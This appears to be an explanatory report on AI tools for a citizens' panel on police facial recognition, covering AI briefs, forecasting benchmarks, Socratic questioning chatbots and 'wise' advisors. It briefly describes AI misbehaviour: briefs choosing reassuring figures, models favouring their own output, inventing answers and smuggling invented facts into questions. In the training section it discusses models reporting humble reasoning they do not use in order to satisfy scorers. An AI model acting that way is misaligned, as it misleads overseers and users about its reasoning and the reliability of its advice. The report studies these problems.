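| Analysis | Compares error rates between groups | It combines tests that used different settings |
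| Brief | Selects the main findings | It chooses the figure that sounds most reassuring |
| Follow-up | Expands a point on request | It works from its own summary and repeats the mistake |

An error in the brief is particularly hard to spot because every sentence may be true. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 faces and raise 50 alerts, 5 of them false. The system could report one false alert for every 20,000 faces, or that one alert in ten is wrong. A passerby may care more about the first figure, but a police officer deciding whether to stop someone after an alert needs the second. A panel that saw only the first figure might let officers act on alerts without further checks.

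The trial's five mistakes are far too few to compare groups of people, so they can't answer her question about Black women. If a brief correctly states that the trial found no significant difference between ethnic groups, the panel might wrongly conclude that the software treats everyone equally. A good brief would add that the trial had little chance of detecting a difference, and point to laboratory tests with many more faces.

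Forethought expects two main difficulties in building such a system. People often find it hard to put the important facts about their situation into words, so the system may never receive them. And language models give good advice in standard situations but do worse when the answer depends on the details. Part of her question is standard, since researchers have often tested the accuracy of face-matching software. But how well it will work on a dark high street with this force's watchlist depends on the details.

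### Following a claim back to its source

Provenance tracing means following a claim back to the evidence behind it. In the system Forethought describes, AI would first break a document into claims and label each one as fact or opinion, and as new or borrowed. It would then follow the citations and guess at sources the writer used without citing them. Next it would rate the reliability of each link, allowing for conflicts of interest and for groups of authors who cite one another. A public database would store the results so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work.

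This could keep the panel from counting the same evidence several times. If a police report, two newspapers and a think tank all describe the software as equally accurate for everyone, the panel seems to have four sources. But if all four rely on a single test by the manufacturer, the panel has only one source, and that source profits from selling the software.

Forethought warns that errors could accumulate along a long chain. If AI identifies each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every link right in about 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains. Tracing therefore works best when the panellist can see every link and open the original document herself. Rating the sources is more subjective than finding them. A tool could show that a test came from the manufacturer without deciding how far to discount it.

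Reliability tracking applies a similar idea to people and organisations. The system would collect someone's public statements and check whether their factual claims agreed with primary sources, their predictions came true and they kept their promises. It would rate each type of statement separately, because a police chief might be accurate about past arrests but far too optimistic about when new equipment will arrive. The panel could use this record to decide which of a witness's statements to question.

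Forethought thinks that developers could build something like this with current technology and that early prototypes exist. The hard cases are vague statements, disputed facts, and people who protect their score by saying nothing interesting or deleting old mistakes. For disputed facts, Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust. But two panellists who distrust each other's sources might then quickly get opposite ratings for the same witness and still disagree.

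Cost is a smaller problem for a panel than for a person reading alone. Forethought estimates that checking every sentence in an hour's reading, about 30 pages, with five AI queries per sentence would use 3 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). This would cost at least a dollar and possibly hundreds. Most people wouldn't pay that to read the news, but a ministry that gives the same 30 pages to fifty panellists would pay only once.

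### AI-written notes on X

Users of the social network X already do some public checking by writing Community Notes, short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. X shows a note to everyone when a large share of readers from across the political spectrum rate it helpful. Bots have written some notes since 2025, and their drafts go through the same human ratings. A bot can respond within minutes, before a false claim has spread, and Forethought puts the cost of covering one post at roughly 1 to 10 cents.

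Forethought would also use AI to predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people have rated it. This would save more time because people take a while to submit ratings. The decision to show a note would then rest on a forecast, which actual ratings would correct later. Even actual ratings don't guarantee that a note is true, since people with different politics can agree on something false. Their agreement does make it harder for one side to use notes to attack the other, but a forecast keeps that protection only as long as it accurately predicts how both sides would rate a note.

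### How well AI handles evidence now

A panel should check even the simple answers that chatbots give. In a pre-election test that NPR reported in November 2026, 14% of the answers chatbots gave in October to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Those questions usually have one right answer, which election officials publish. The panel's questions are harder, and much of the evidence on them is old, disputed or hard to find in long documents.

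The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on work closer to writing a brief. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it gave them tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their output by the standards it applies to people. In October the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

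A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stay with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is the main job of a brief. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The panel's organisers therefore shouldn't rely on a model to review its own brief, but it could compile the evidence and a human researcher could say what matters most.

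Epoch's staff are specialists, and they hold work to a higher standard than a panel with one weekend could meet unaided. An AI brief that falls short of that standard may still be better than what fifty members of the public could assemble in an afternoon.

### AI forecasters and expert forecasters

Forecasting has the clearest ground truth of any of these tasks, and researchers have measured it most thoroughly. In the first months of 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. It also had ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answer 99 of the questions. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

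Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't help a bot get in. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared them. If an event happened, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question was

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bots</sub> / *p*<sub>professionals</sub>),

where each *p* is the probability that the team had given to the event. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average into an example. It shows what the bots would have said about an event that did happen if the professionals had given it 80%.

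| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest comparison of professional forecasters and AI bots. The professionals led in both 2026 tournaments, but by margins small enough to be chance. The spring result is compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4, so it is fair to call the two groups roughly equal. The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals finished above every bot in the summer. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so people using AI forecasts should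 combine only a few good systems.

A second comparison reaches a similar result, though its evidence about the humans is weaker. ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting research. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final answer.

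The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the AI systems with people who stopped making predictions for it two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions with each other when forecasting. Both complaints mostly don't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals answered the same questions in the same week as the AI systems and could talk to each other.

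Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows some models the market price. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested and found none that reliably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters therefore haven't shown that they add much to the market on these questions either. This matters for the panel because an AI system that does well by copying prices couldn't do so for watchlists in Croydon, which have no betting market.

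### Forecasting the effect of a decision

The panel needs to know what would happen under each policy, such as how many arrests police would make if they needed a judge's warrant for each use of the cameras. Forecasters call these conditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

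Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. If towns install cameras when crime is already rising, crime will tend to be higher in towns with cameras, and correctly predicting this doesn't show what effect the cameras have. Alexander describes one possible remedy: forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but feasible for AI. The institute is testing whether this works in Freeciv, a strategy game where, unlike in Croydon, researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

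AI and human forecasters have both predicted AI progress badly. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September. One surprise proves little, but he says forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. A panel on the pace of AI would therefore be relying on forecasters in the field where they have been wrong most consistently.

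### Searching and checking

AI can greatly reduce the time spent searching for evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that AI can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take him a week, which is 80 times faster if his week has 40 working hours. He is an experienced forecaster, but he has a stake in the claim because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In one case, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official documents.

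AI saved the invented panel 26.6 hours of evidence and drafting, so the panel still comes out ahead unless checking takes longer than that. If the brief contains 60 factual claims and 8 are wrong, which is close to the error rate in the voting test, one person spending five minutes on each claim would need five hours to check them all. She could instead check ten at random, which is a good way to decide whether to trust the brief because she has a 79% chance of finding at least one error. But on average she would find only one or two of the eight, so a small sample is a poor way to correct the brief.

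If fifty panellists divide the same five hours of checking equally, each spends six minutes, provided that the brief links every claim to its source and the panellists trust one another's checks. Some claims will take much longer than five minutes to check, especially if someone has to read a technical report. The panel should spend that extra time on the few claims that could change its answer, such as whether the software makes more mistakes with Black women's faces, and accept that it may miss minor errors, such as a wrong date in a footnote.

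The witnesses are well placed to spot what the brief leaves out, which a line-by-line check can't reveal. The organisers could send it to the police and the campaigners on Friday and ask each side what is missing. Both have good reason to notice an omission that hurts their case, and reading the thirty pages would take each side about an hour.

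## AI that asks questions so that people reflect

A panellist who has read an accurate brief still has to work out what she thinks. The organisers could give everyone an hour alone with a notebook. This would be efficient because fifty people can think at the same time but have to take turns speaking. Time alone might also change more minds than a debate. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries shifted their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

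People who think alone tend to collect reasons for what they already believe, and they overestimate how well they understand a policy. Reflection aids use questions to try to correct both habits.

### Why thinking alone often fails

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved largely for arguing with other people. In an argument, people can look for reasons that support their own side and leave their opponents to find the flaws. Someone thinking alone still looks for supporting reasons, but nobody raises objections. A panellist who likes the cameras may spend her hour imagining the criminals they could catch, and become more certain without learning anything.

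She may also think she understands how the cameras work until she tries to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who explained step by step how a policy would produce its effects became less sure they understood it and took less extreme positions on it. Listing reasons for their view did not have this effect.

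The finding about extreme positions has not held up. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, the study's entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two failed attempts to replicate it. In the 2021 attempt, by Crawford and Ruscio, people who explained a policy again felt they understood it less well, but their positions were no more moderate. The other attempt, which FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* dates to 2023, found more extreme positions among people who had put their understanding into words. A questioning tool might therefore show a panellist what she doesn't know without making her more moderate, which would be a failure only if its designers wanted moderation.

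### Seven minutes with a questioner

In an invented example, a panellist who supports the cameras because they catch wanted men talks to a chatbot on Saturday morning. It asks her to explain, step by step, how a camera leads to an arrest. She types that the camera recognises a man on the watchlist and officers stop him. The chatbot asks who decides which names go on the list, and she supposes that a judge does. It asks whether she knows this or is assuming it, and whether her view would change if the police chose the names themselves. She thinks it would. Then it asks what an opponent of the cameras might say about a man stopped by mistake. She answers that he might miss a job interview and have nobody to complain to.

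She still supports the cameras, but she now has a question for the police witness and a condition she hadn't considered. The chatbot didn't suggest a conclusion, but its questions about the watchlist showed her a gap in her knowledge, and its question about the wrongly stopped man made her argue the other side.

### Socratic assistants and guardian angels

The model for such tools is Socrates, who taught by questioning people about their own beliefs. Before today's chatbots existed, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant for moral decisions. The user would give her own answer first. The system would then ask what she meant by a word, whether the facts supported her answer and whether two of her claims contradicted each other. It might also warn her that she was too tired to decide well.

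Lara and Deckers contrasted this with systems that take a person's values and calculate a recommendation from them. Users of such systems would get little practice in moral reasoning and have little reason to question their initial values. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, added that to improve people morally more than human teaching could, AI would have to strengthen their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, wanted developers to turn "robot secretaries into Socratic gadflies".

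Forethought has sketched two such tools in more detail. The first, reflection scaffolding, is an AI coach that a person consults when a decision feels difficult. It could draw on her journal, voice notes, calendar and, if she allows it, video of her reactions to a topic. It uses these to build a psychological map of her, which is encrypted and stored on her device. She and the system agree on what kind of help she wants. She then does most of the talking, while the system looks for places where a question, an observation or some disagreement might help. It tries to separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want, and suggests small experiments and later check-ins. If it detects a mental health crisis, it refers her to an expert.

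The second tool, which Forethought calls a guardian angel, runs all the time and interrupts when a person seems about to do something she will regret. It reads her recent messages, document changes, recipients, calendar and earlier commitments, on her own device where possible. Some detectors look for legal, financial, privacy or personal risks, and others for signs that she is tired or in a hurry. The system then chooses how strongly to intervene. In the invented examples below, the panel's chair is writing to the ministry late on Sunday night.

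| Intervention | When the chair might see it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She is sending the timetable |
| A small visual cue that she can expand | She has left two panellists off the list of recipients |
| A gentle question | Her draft says that everyone agrees, but three members asked for changes |
| An explicit warning with an analysis | Her draft names a member who asked to stay anonymous |
| An alert to someone she trusts, if she has chosen this option | She is about to send it anyway |

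The system would also offer alternatives, such as rewriting the message, waiting until morning or asking a colleague to read it. It would delay only the few actions that look risky, so it would take much less time than a rule that every message must wait overnight.

Serious mistakes are rare, however, so even a good detector would raise many false alarms for each real one. Suppose an official sends 500 messages a week and would regret one of them. A detector that catches 90% of regrettable messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise about ten false alarms a week and at most one real one. Forethought expects people to tolerate a guardian angel only once it is very reliable. Even useful interruptions can annoy people. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* describes a trial in which 15 professionals used an AI agent that interrupted meetings with questions when the discussion drifted.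 They found it effective but socially disruptive, and preferred a display that quietly compared the topics under discussion with the meeting's goals.

The people who would gain most from reflection scaffolding may be the least likely to use it, because people must be somewhat open to changing their minds before they will try an AI coach. Forethought worries especially about decision-makers in governments and AI companies whose views are already fixed. A citizens' panel can partly avoid this problem by making the questioning part of the programme.

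### An experiment with 391 groups

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested whether questions from an AI improve the discussion that follows. They used the questioning half of Revel and Pénigaud's AI Reflector, without the written synthesis. Revel co-authored the study, so this is a test of the idea by people who believe in it.

The 1,173 US participants each read a short, neutral introduction to one of three policies and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and letting local police use live facial recognition. Participants then spent seven minutes talking to the AI Reflector, doing a written exercise or watching an unrelated video. They rated their agreement again, discussed the policy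 for ten minutes in an anonymous text chat with two others who had done the same activity, and gave a final rating.

The written exercise asked participants to give their view and main reason, state what they knew and what they were assuming, and describe how someone who disagreed might argue. Participants in the AI condition saw the same three prompts, so any difference between the two conditions should come mostly from the AI's responses.

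Under its instructions, the chatbot could ask once for the main reason behind a view, but could not keep asking for reasons on the same side. It could ask how the policy would work step by step. It could also raise an opposing consideration, but not raise a string of objections that might make the person defensive. It was not to praise or criticise a position or try to make it less extreme. It had no web access, so when someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search. In the last two minutes, it helped the person sum up their view.

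### Scoring the discussions

Li and colleagues measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for scoring political debates. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of good public argument, in which people justify their claims and take other people's claims seriously. The version used in this experiment scored every relevant message on seven scales.

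| Scale | Points | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what others have said |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete arguments |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good or to the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Saying something positive about people the policy affects |
| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Saying something positive about another person's proposal |
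| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an objection and valuing it |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Seeking common ground on the policy itself |

A message that only says "I'm against it" gets few points. Li and colleagues give an example of a high-scoring message, in which a participant accepted that live facial recognition has advantages but called it "too wide a dragnet" and argued that searches after a crime, backed by a warrant, would do the same job.

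The groups that had talked to the chatbot averaged 0.23 points more per message than those that had watched the video, and 0.19 more than those that had done the written exercise. The written exercise was not detectably better than the video.

Researchers often report such a gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary:

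*d* = (average with AI − average without) / standard deviation.

The chatbot's advantage was *d* = 0.31 over the video and *d* = 0.27 over the written exercise. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. With *d* = 0.31, about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. A randomly chosen AI group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. An organiser in the room wouldn't notice an improvement of this size, but it is reasonable for an activity that takes seven minutes.

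### Who benefited, and why

Most of the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start. In those groups, the chatbot's advantage was 0.38 over the video and 0.30 over the written exercise. Li and colleagues detected no benefit in the 88 groups without opposing views, but with so few groups, the benefit could still be as large as the overall average. These groups were also unevenly spread across topics, making up 53% of the groups on public broadcasting and 17% of those on facial recognition.

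Discussion among like-minded people made their views more extreme in every condition, by an average of 0.32 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Discussion in mixed groups made almost no difference. The panel's organisers should therefore seat supporters and opponents of the cameras together, whether or not they use a chatbot.

The chatbot raised scores among both weak and strong contributors, while the written exercise mainly helped those already near the top. Written exercises may suit people who are used to questioning themselves on paper, but many members of a randomly chosen panel won't have that habit.

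The improvement doesn't seem to come from showing people how little they know. In the written exercise, 42% of participants admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with 22% of those who talked to the chatbot. People who admitted a gap rated their understanding lower but did not have better discussions later. Those who did the written exercise also took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, as Mercier and Sperber would predict.

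The chatbot's users, on the other hand, rated their understanding of their opponents' reasons before the discussion higher than the other participants rated theirs. The difference was small and barely shrank during the discussion, although by the end it was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that considering the other side helped more than feeling ignorant. Two participants who both began strongly opposed to facial recognition illustrate this. The one who had only written told the group about police misusing cameras and worried about mistaken identity. The one who had talked to the chatbot was just as opposed at the end, but also acknowledged that the technology could find criminals and missing people. Li and colleagues chose the pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence by itself.

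### When people changed their minds

The AI Reflector made people reconsider earlier without making them change their minds more overall.

| | AI questions | Written exercise | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
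| Average change from first rating to last (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

During the discussion, people who had watched the video moved by 0.70 points on average and those who had talked to the chatbot by 0.55. So even the chatbot's users changed their views more in the discussion than in the session before it, although some of the change that would have happened in the discussion happened in the session instead. The changes in the two stages add up to more than the total change because some people moved one way and then back.

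On average, participants ended about a third of a point more opposed to facial recognition and to the Medicaid requirement, while their views on public broadcasting barely moved. These shifts went in the same direction in all three conditions, including among people who had only watched a video, so the chatbot is unlikely to have caused them. The introductions, the discussions or the kind of people who took part are more likely explanations. This comparison measures change over the whole experiment, so it could miss an effect of the chatbot that the discussion later cancelled out. Li and colleagues also warn that even a carefully neutral AI could subtly steer opinion, and that commercial chatbots, which companies build to answer questions, may behave differently from theirs.

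Chatbot sessions suit a panel short of time mainly because every member can have one at once. A human interviewer who gave each of the fifty panellists seven minutes would need almost six hours, half the weekend's meeting time. Together, the fifty chatbot sessions would take seven minutes, or no meeting time if the panellists did them at home on Friday.

We don't know whether the panel could then finish sooner, because every group in the experiment had the same ten minutes. The distance between a group's two most opposed members shrank by 0.56 points after AI questions and by 0.37 after the video, which hints that prepared groups might reach agreement faster. An experiment could test this directly by letting groups stop when they were ready.

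### Better discussions and better conclusions

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, asked the questions and produced the scores. If participants picked up phrasing from the chatbot that the model tends to score highly, their scores would rise even if their discussions were no better. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88, but the two models might share biases.

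Li and colleagues also had people score 108 of the messages. The human and AI totals correlated at 0.70, which is fairly strong, but they were within one point of each other for only 48% of the messages both judged relevant. On respect for groups, the correlation was just 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score. Averaging scores over a whole discussion tends to cancel out random errors in single messages, but it wouldn't remove a consistent preference for the chatbot's style.

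Even a perfect judge would measure only how people argue, because the index gives no points for being right. A panellist would score highly for writing that the cameras cut crime in Croydon, that this helps the poorest residents most, and that requiring a warrant would answer her neighbour's reasonable worry about privacy. Nobody has shown that the cameras caused the fall in crime, but that wouldn't lower her score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AI questions lead groups to better conclusions, and researchers would need a task with known answers to test that.

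### Questions compared with explanations

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) gave such a task to 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. The study compared AI explanations with AI questions. For the Croydon claim, the AI might explain that crime may have fallen elsewhere too, or it might ask, "If crime fell after the cameras arrived, does it follow that the cameras caused it?"

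People who were asked questions recognised flawed statements better than those who got explanations or no help, even though the explanations came from a system that was always right. This is good evidence that people can learn more from a well-aimed question than from a correct answer. But a system that already knows where the flaw is can aim its question there. Nobody can give the AI a list of flaws in advance when a panel is discussing whether police should need a warrant, and a question about a sound argument might make a panellist doubt it for no reason.

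*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to accurate sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and people spent longer on the task when they had them. So for factual questions, a panellist may need a source to open more than a question to think about.

*Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of AI decision aids, found that questions appeared to make the decision simpler but lowered people's trust in the AI, perhaps by drawing attention to its limitations. Lower trust might help if people had trusted the AI too much, but it could also make them ignore a good tool.

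Experts may find the questions too obvious. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a tool that predicts how well treatments for back pain will work and asks questions alongside the predictions, such as whether the patient's age of 47 mattered. The specialists generally didn't think the questions would help them reflect, because they already considered such things or thought them unimportant. They saw some value for novices, and for themselves at the end of a long day. They wanted questions that fitted the case, raised something outside their usual reasoning, came at the right moment, and didn't take too much effort to answer. Six interviews can't show whether the questions improve treatment. Still, a police witness would probably find the invented chatbot's question about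 the watchlist just as obvious, though the panellist did not.

Fischer and colleagues also had a language model write the questions, and a few of the questions mentioned facts that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. An error like this is easy to miss because the fact is assumed in the question without being stated. If a chatbot asks a panellist how she would weigh the cameras' thirty wrongful arrests, she may go to her table believing there were thirty. Fischer and colleagues suggest giving the model reference material, and the panel could use its checked brief for this.

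Questions alone may also leave people with too few ideas. Microsoft tested two AI assistants with 21 people in a simulated investment task. One recommended investments, and the other asked users to explain their reasoning before it responded. People built more diversified portfolios with the assistant that asked for their reasoning and felt that it supported their thinking, but they had to work harder. The assistant that recommended investments gave them more new ideas, though these often fitted less well with their thinking. A panellist who hears only questions might examine her own view thoroughly but never learn of an option that nobody at her table had thought of, such as letting the cameras' legal authority expire after two years unless Parliament renews it.

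## AI advisors designed to be wise

Suppose the panel has to decide whether the police may put missing people on the watchlist as well as wanted ones. An intelligent advisor could estimate how many missing people the cameras would find and what the searches would cost. A wise advisor would also ask whether all of them want to be found. Some adults who disappear are hiding from a violent partner, and the partner may be the person who reported them missing. If the panel overlooks this, it could recommend a rule that helps the partner find them.

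An advisor can point out such dangers, propose a rule and defend it, while a questioning tool leaves people to discover the dangers themselves. Using an advisor suits a panel with only one weekend, but it also makes it easier for panellists to accept a conclusion without thinking.

### What wisdom adds to intelligence

People who want wise AI usually define intelligence as the ability to reach a goal. They take wisdom to include asking whether the goal is a good one, knowing what one doesn't know, and seeing a problem from several sides, though their definitions otherwise differ.

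In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. It defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors", which included noticing when familiar categories rest on a mistaken assumption. "People the police are looking for" is such a category, since it groups a burglar with a frightened wife. The prize-winning entry *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* quotes and disputes AI Impacts' definition.

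Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, won third prize. His *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* deliberately keeps its definition of wisdom loose. He thinks there are several kinds of wisdom and that a useful system would need to be fairly good at many of them. His example is a coalition of AI safety groups that plans and cooperates wisely and persuades others without manipulating them. He invites readers to substitute whatever kinds they consider most valuable for humanity's future. Such a loose definition is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but nobody could test a system against it.

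*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, gives the most detailed definition of wisdom. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that calculation can't settle. A problem may be intractable because it involves values with no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the decision will change what people want. The question about missing people has all three features. There is no common scale for weighing a child's safety against an adult's privacy, nobody can foresee every way a violent partner might exploit the system, and residents who have lived with cameras for ten years may care about privacy more or less than they do now.

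The competition defines wisdom by its results, while Johnson and colleagues describe a way of reasoning. A careless advisor can avoid large errors for years by luck, and careful reasoning doesn't always prevent a terrible mistake. The panel cares more about the result, but on Sunday afternoon it can only examine the reasoning.

### Thinking about one's own thinking

Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about her patient's history. Two sensible rules, to trust her own judgement and to trust people who know more, conflict in this case. To choose between them, she has to think about the limits of her own knowledge. Psychologists call this metacognition, monitoring and regulating one's own reasoning.

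In this account, people handle hard problems with rules of thumb, stories about what might happen and formal calculations. They use metacognition to find the information these methods need, choose between the methods when they disagree, and check whether the result makes sense. An advisor to the panel might start with two rules: find vulnerable people quickly, and don't reveal where anyone is without their consent. It would then ask who reports people missing, and might give the first rule priority for children and the second for most adults. Finally, it would imagine an officer applying the draft policy to a woman in hiding, and revise the policy if the officer ended up telling her husband where she was.

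Johnson and colleagues name six metacognitive strategies that wise people use. The right-hand column applies them to the invented panel.

| Strategy | What it involves | What the advisor might point out |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing what one does and doesn't know | It has no figures on how many missing adults are hiding from someone |
| Epistemic deference | Relying on other people's expertise where appropriate | A domestic abuse charity may understand this risk better than the police witness |
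| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways events could unfold | An officer might find a woman and tell her family where she is |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how one situation resembles or differs from another | An adult may choose to disappear, but an eight-year-old needs finding |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several viewpoints | The panel has heard from relatives but from nobody who left on purpose |
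| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and reconciling conflicting interests | Police could confirm that an adult is safe without giving her location |

These strategies go beyond judging how likely an answer is to be right, a skill researchers have studied far more. Language models already have some simple metacognitive abilities, such as telling whether a step in an easier mathematics problem went in the right direction. But Johnson and colleagues say that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and misjudge how strong their evidence is. The studies cited for these failures are from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better.

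### Training a model to reason wisely

Developers usually reward a model for its answers more than for how it reached them. A model might learn to write that "there are many perspectives" because human judges like the phrase, without using any of those perspectives.

Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a strategy such as humility, and then to carry out that strategy. Alternatively, developers could ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when both are right. A model that gave good advice about missing adults without recognising how little information it had about them would then get no reward.

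Other ideas change how the system works during use. It could pause to look for more evidence when its confidence falls below a set level, or gradually give less weight to sources that have led it into mistakes. A separately trained model could check each answer for contradictions. The easiest option is to ask the model "could you be wrong?", which prompts it to consider possible errors and biases. Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* reports that the researchers now plan to work with industry on computational models of human wisdom.

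However, a model's account of its reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Johnson and colleagues accept this, and it is a serious problem for their training proposals, because rewarding a model for reporting a humble strategy may teach it to report one without using it. Leong similarly worries that a model could learn just enough shallow self-examination to satisfy the people scoring its tests.

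### Tests of wise reasoning

Psychologists find wisdom hard to measure even in people. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* uses a 21-item questionnaire that covers taking other people's perspectives, expecting change, recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise and imagining oneself as an observer. When the same people answered it two years apart, their scores correlated at 0.48. Scores correlated with other measures of wisdom at only 0.19 to 0.39, so someone who looks wise on one test may not look wise on another. Participants rated how useful each strategy would be, and a chatbot could easily give all 21 the top rating.

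To test models for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would give them detailed social dilemmas and have people score their reasoning against criteria set in advance. The dilemmas would need to be new, because models have been trained on the published ones, and some should involve choices that AI agents may face themselves. But they think only real-world experience can show whether a system is wise, so they want institutions to adopt such systems slowly.

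Current models already do very well on one questionnaire about ethical dilemmas. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine families of models on five virtues over 44 runs. Practical wisdom had the highest average, 90.4 out of 100, and temperance the lowest, 76.9. The families scored similarly on practical wisdom. Llama was lowest at 87.4, and Qwen was highest, just above GPT at 92.3. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model would advise, because it can choose the wise answer to a written dilemma and still fail to notice the dilemma in a police briefing.

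In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) reports a test closer to real advice. Six chatbot set-ups, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, advised on five medical cases, such as chest pain and stroke. Each case had six stages, which could introduce new evidence, irrelevant details or manipulative pressure. Evaluators, most of them physicians, scored the advice from 0 to 4 without knowing which chatbot had given it. Attention to long-term consequences had the lowest average score of the seven items, 2.70, and was lowest or tied for lowest in five of the six set-ups. Evaluators flagged critical errors in 4 of the 71 completed records, though nobody checked the flags. Piran warns against using such a small exploratory study to rank the chatbots or judge their safety. Still, if wisdom means avoiding large errors, an advisor most needs to do well on long-term consequences.

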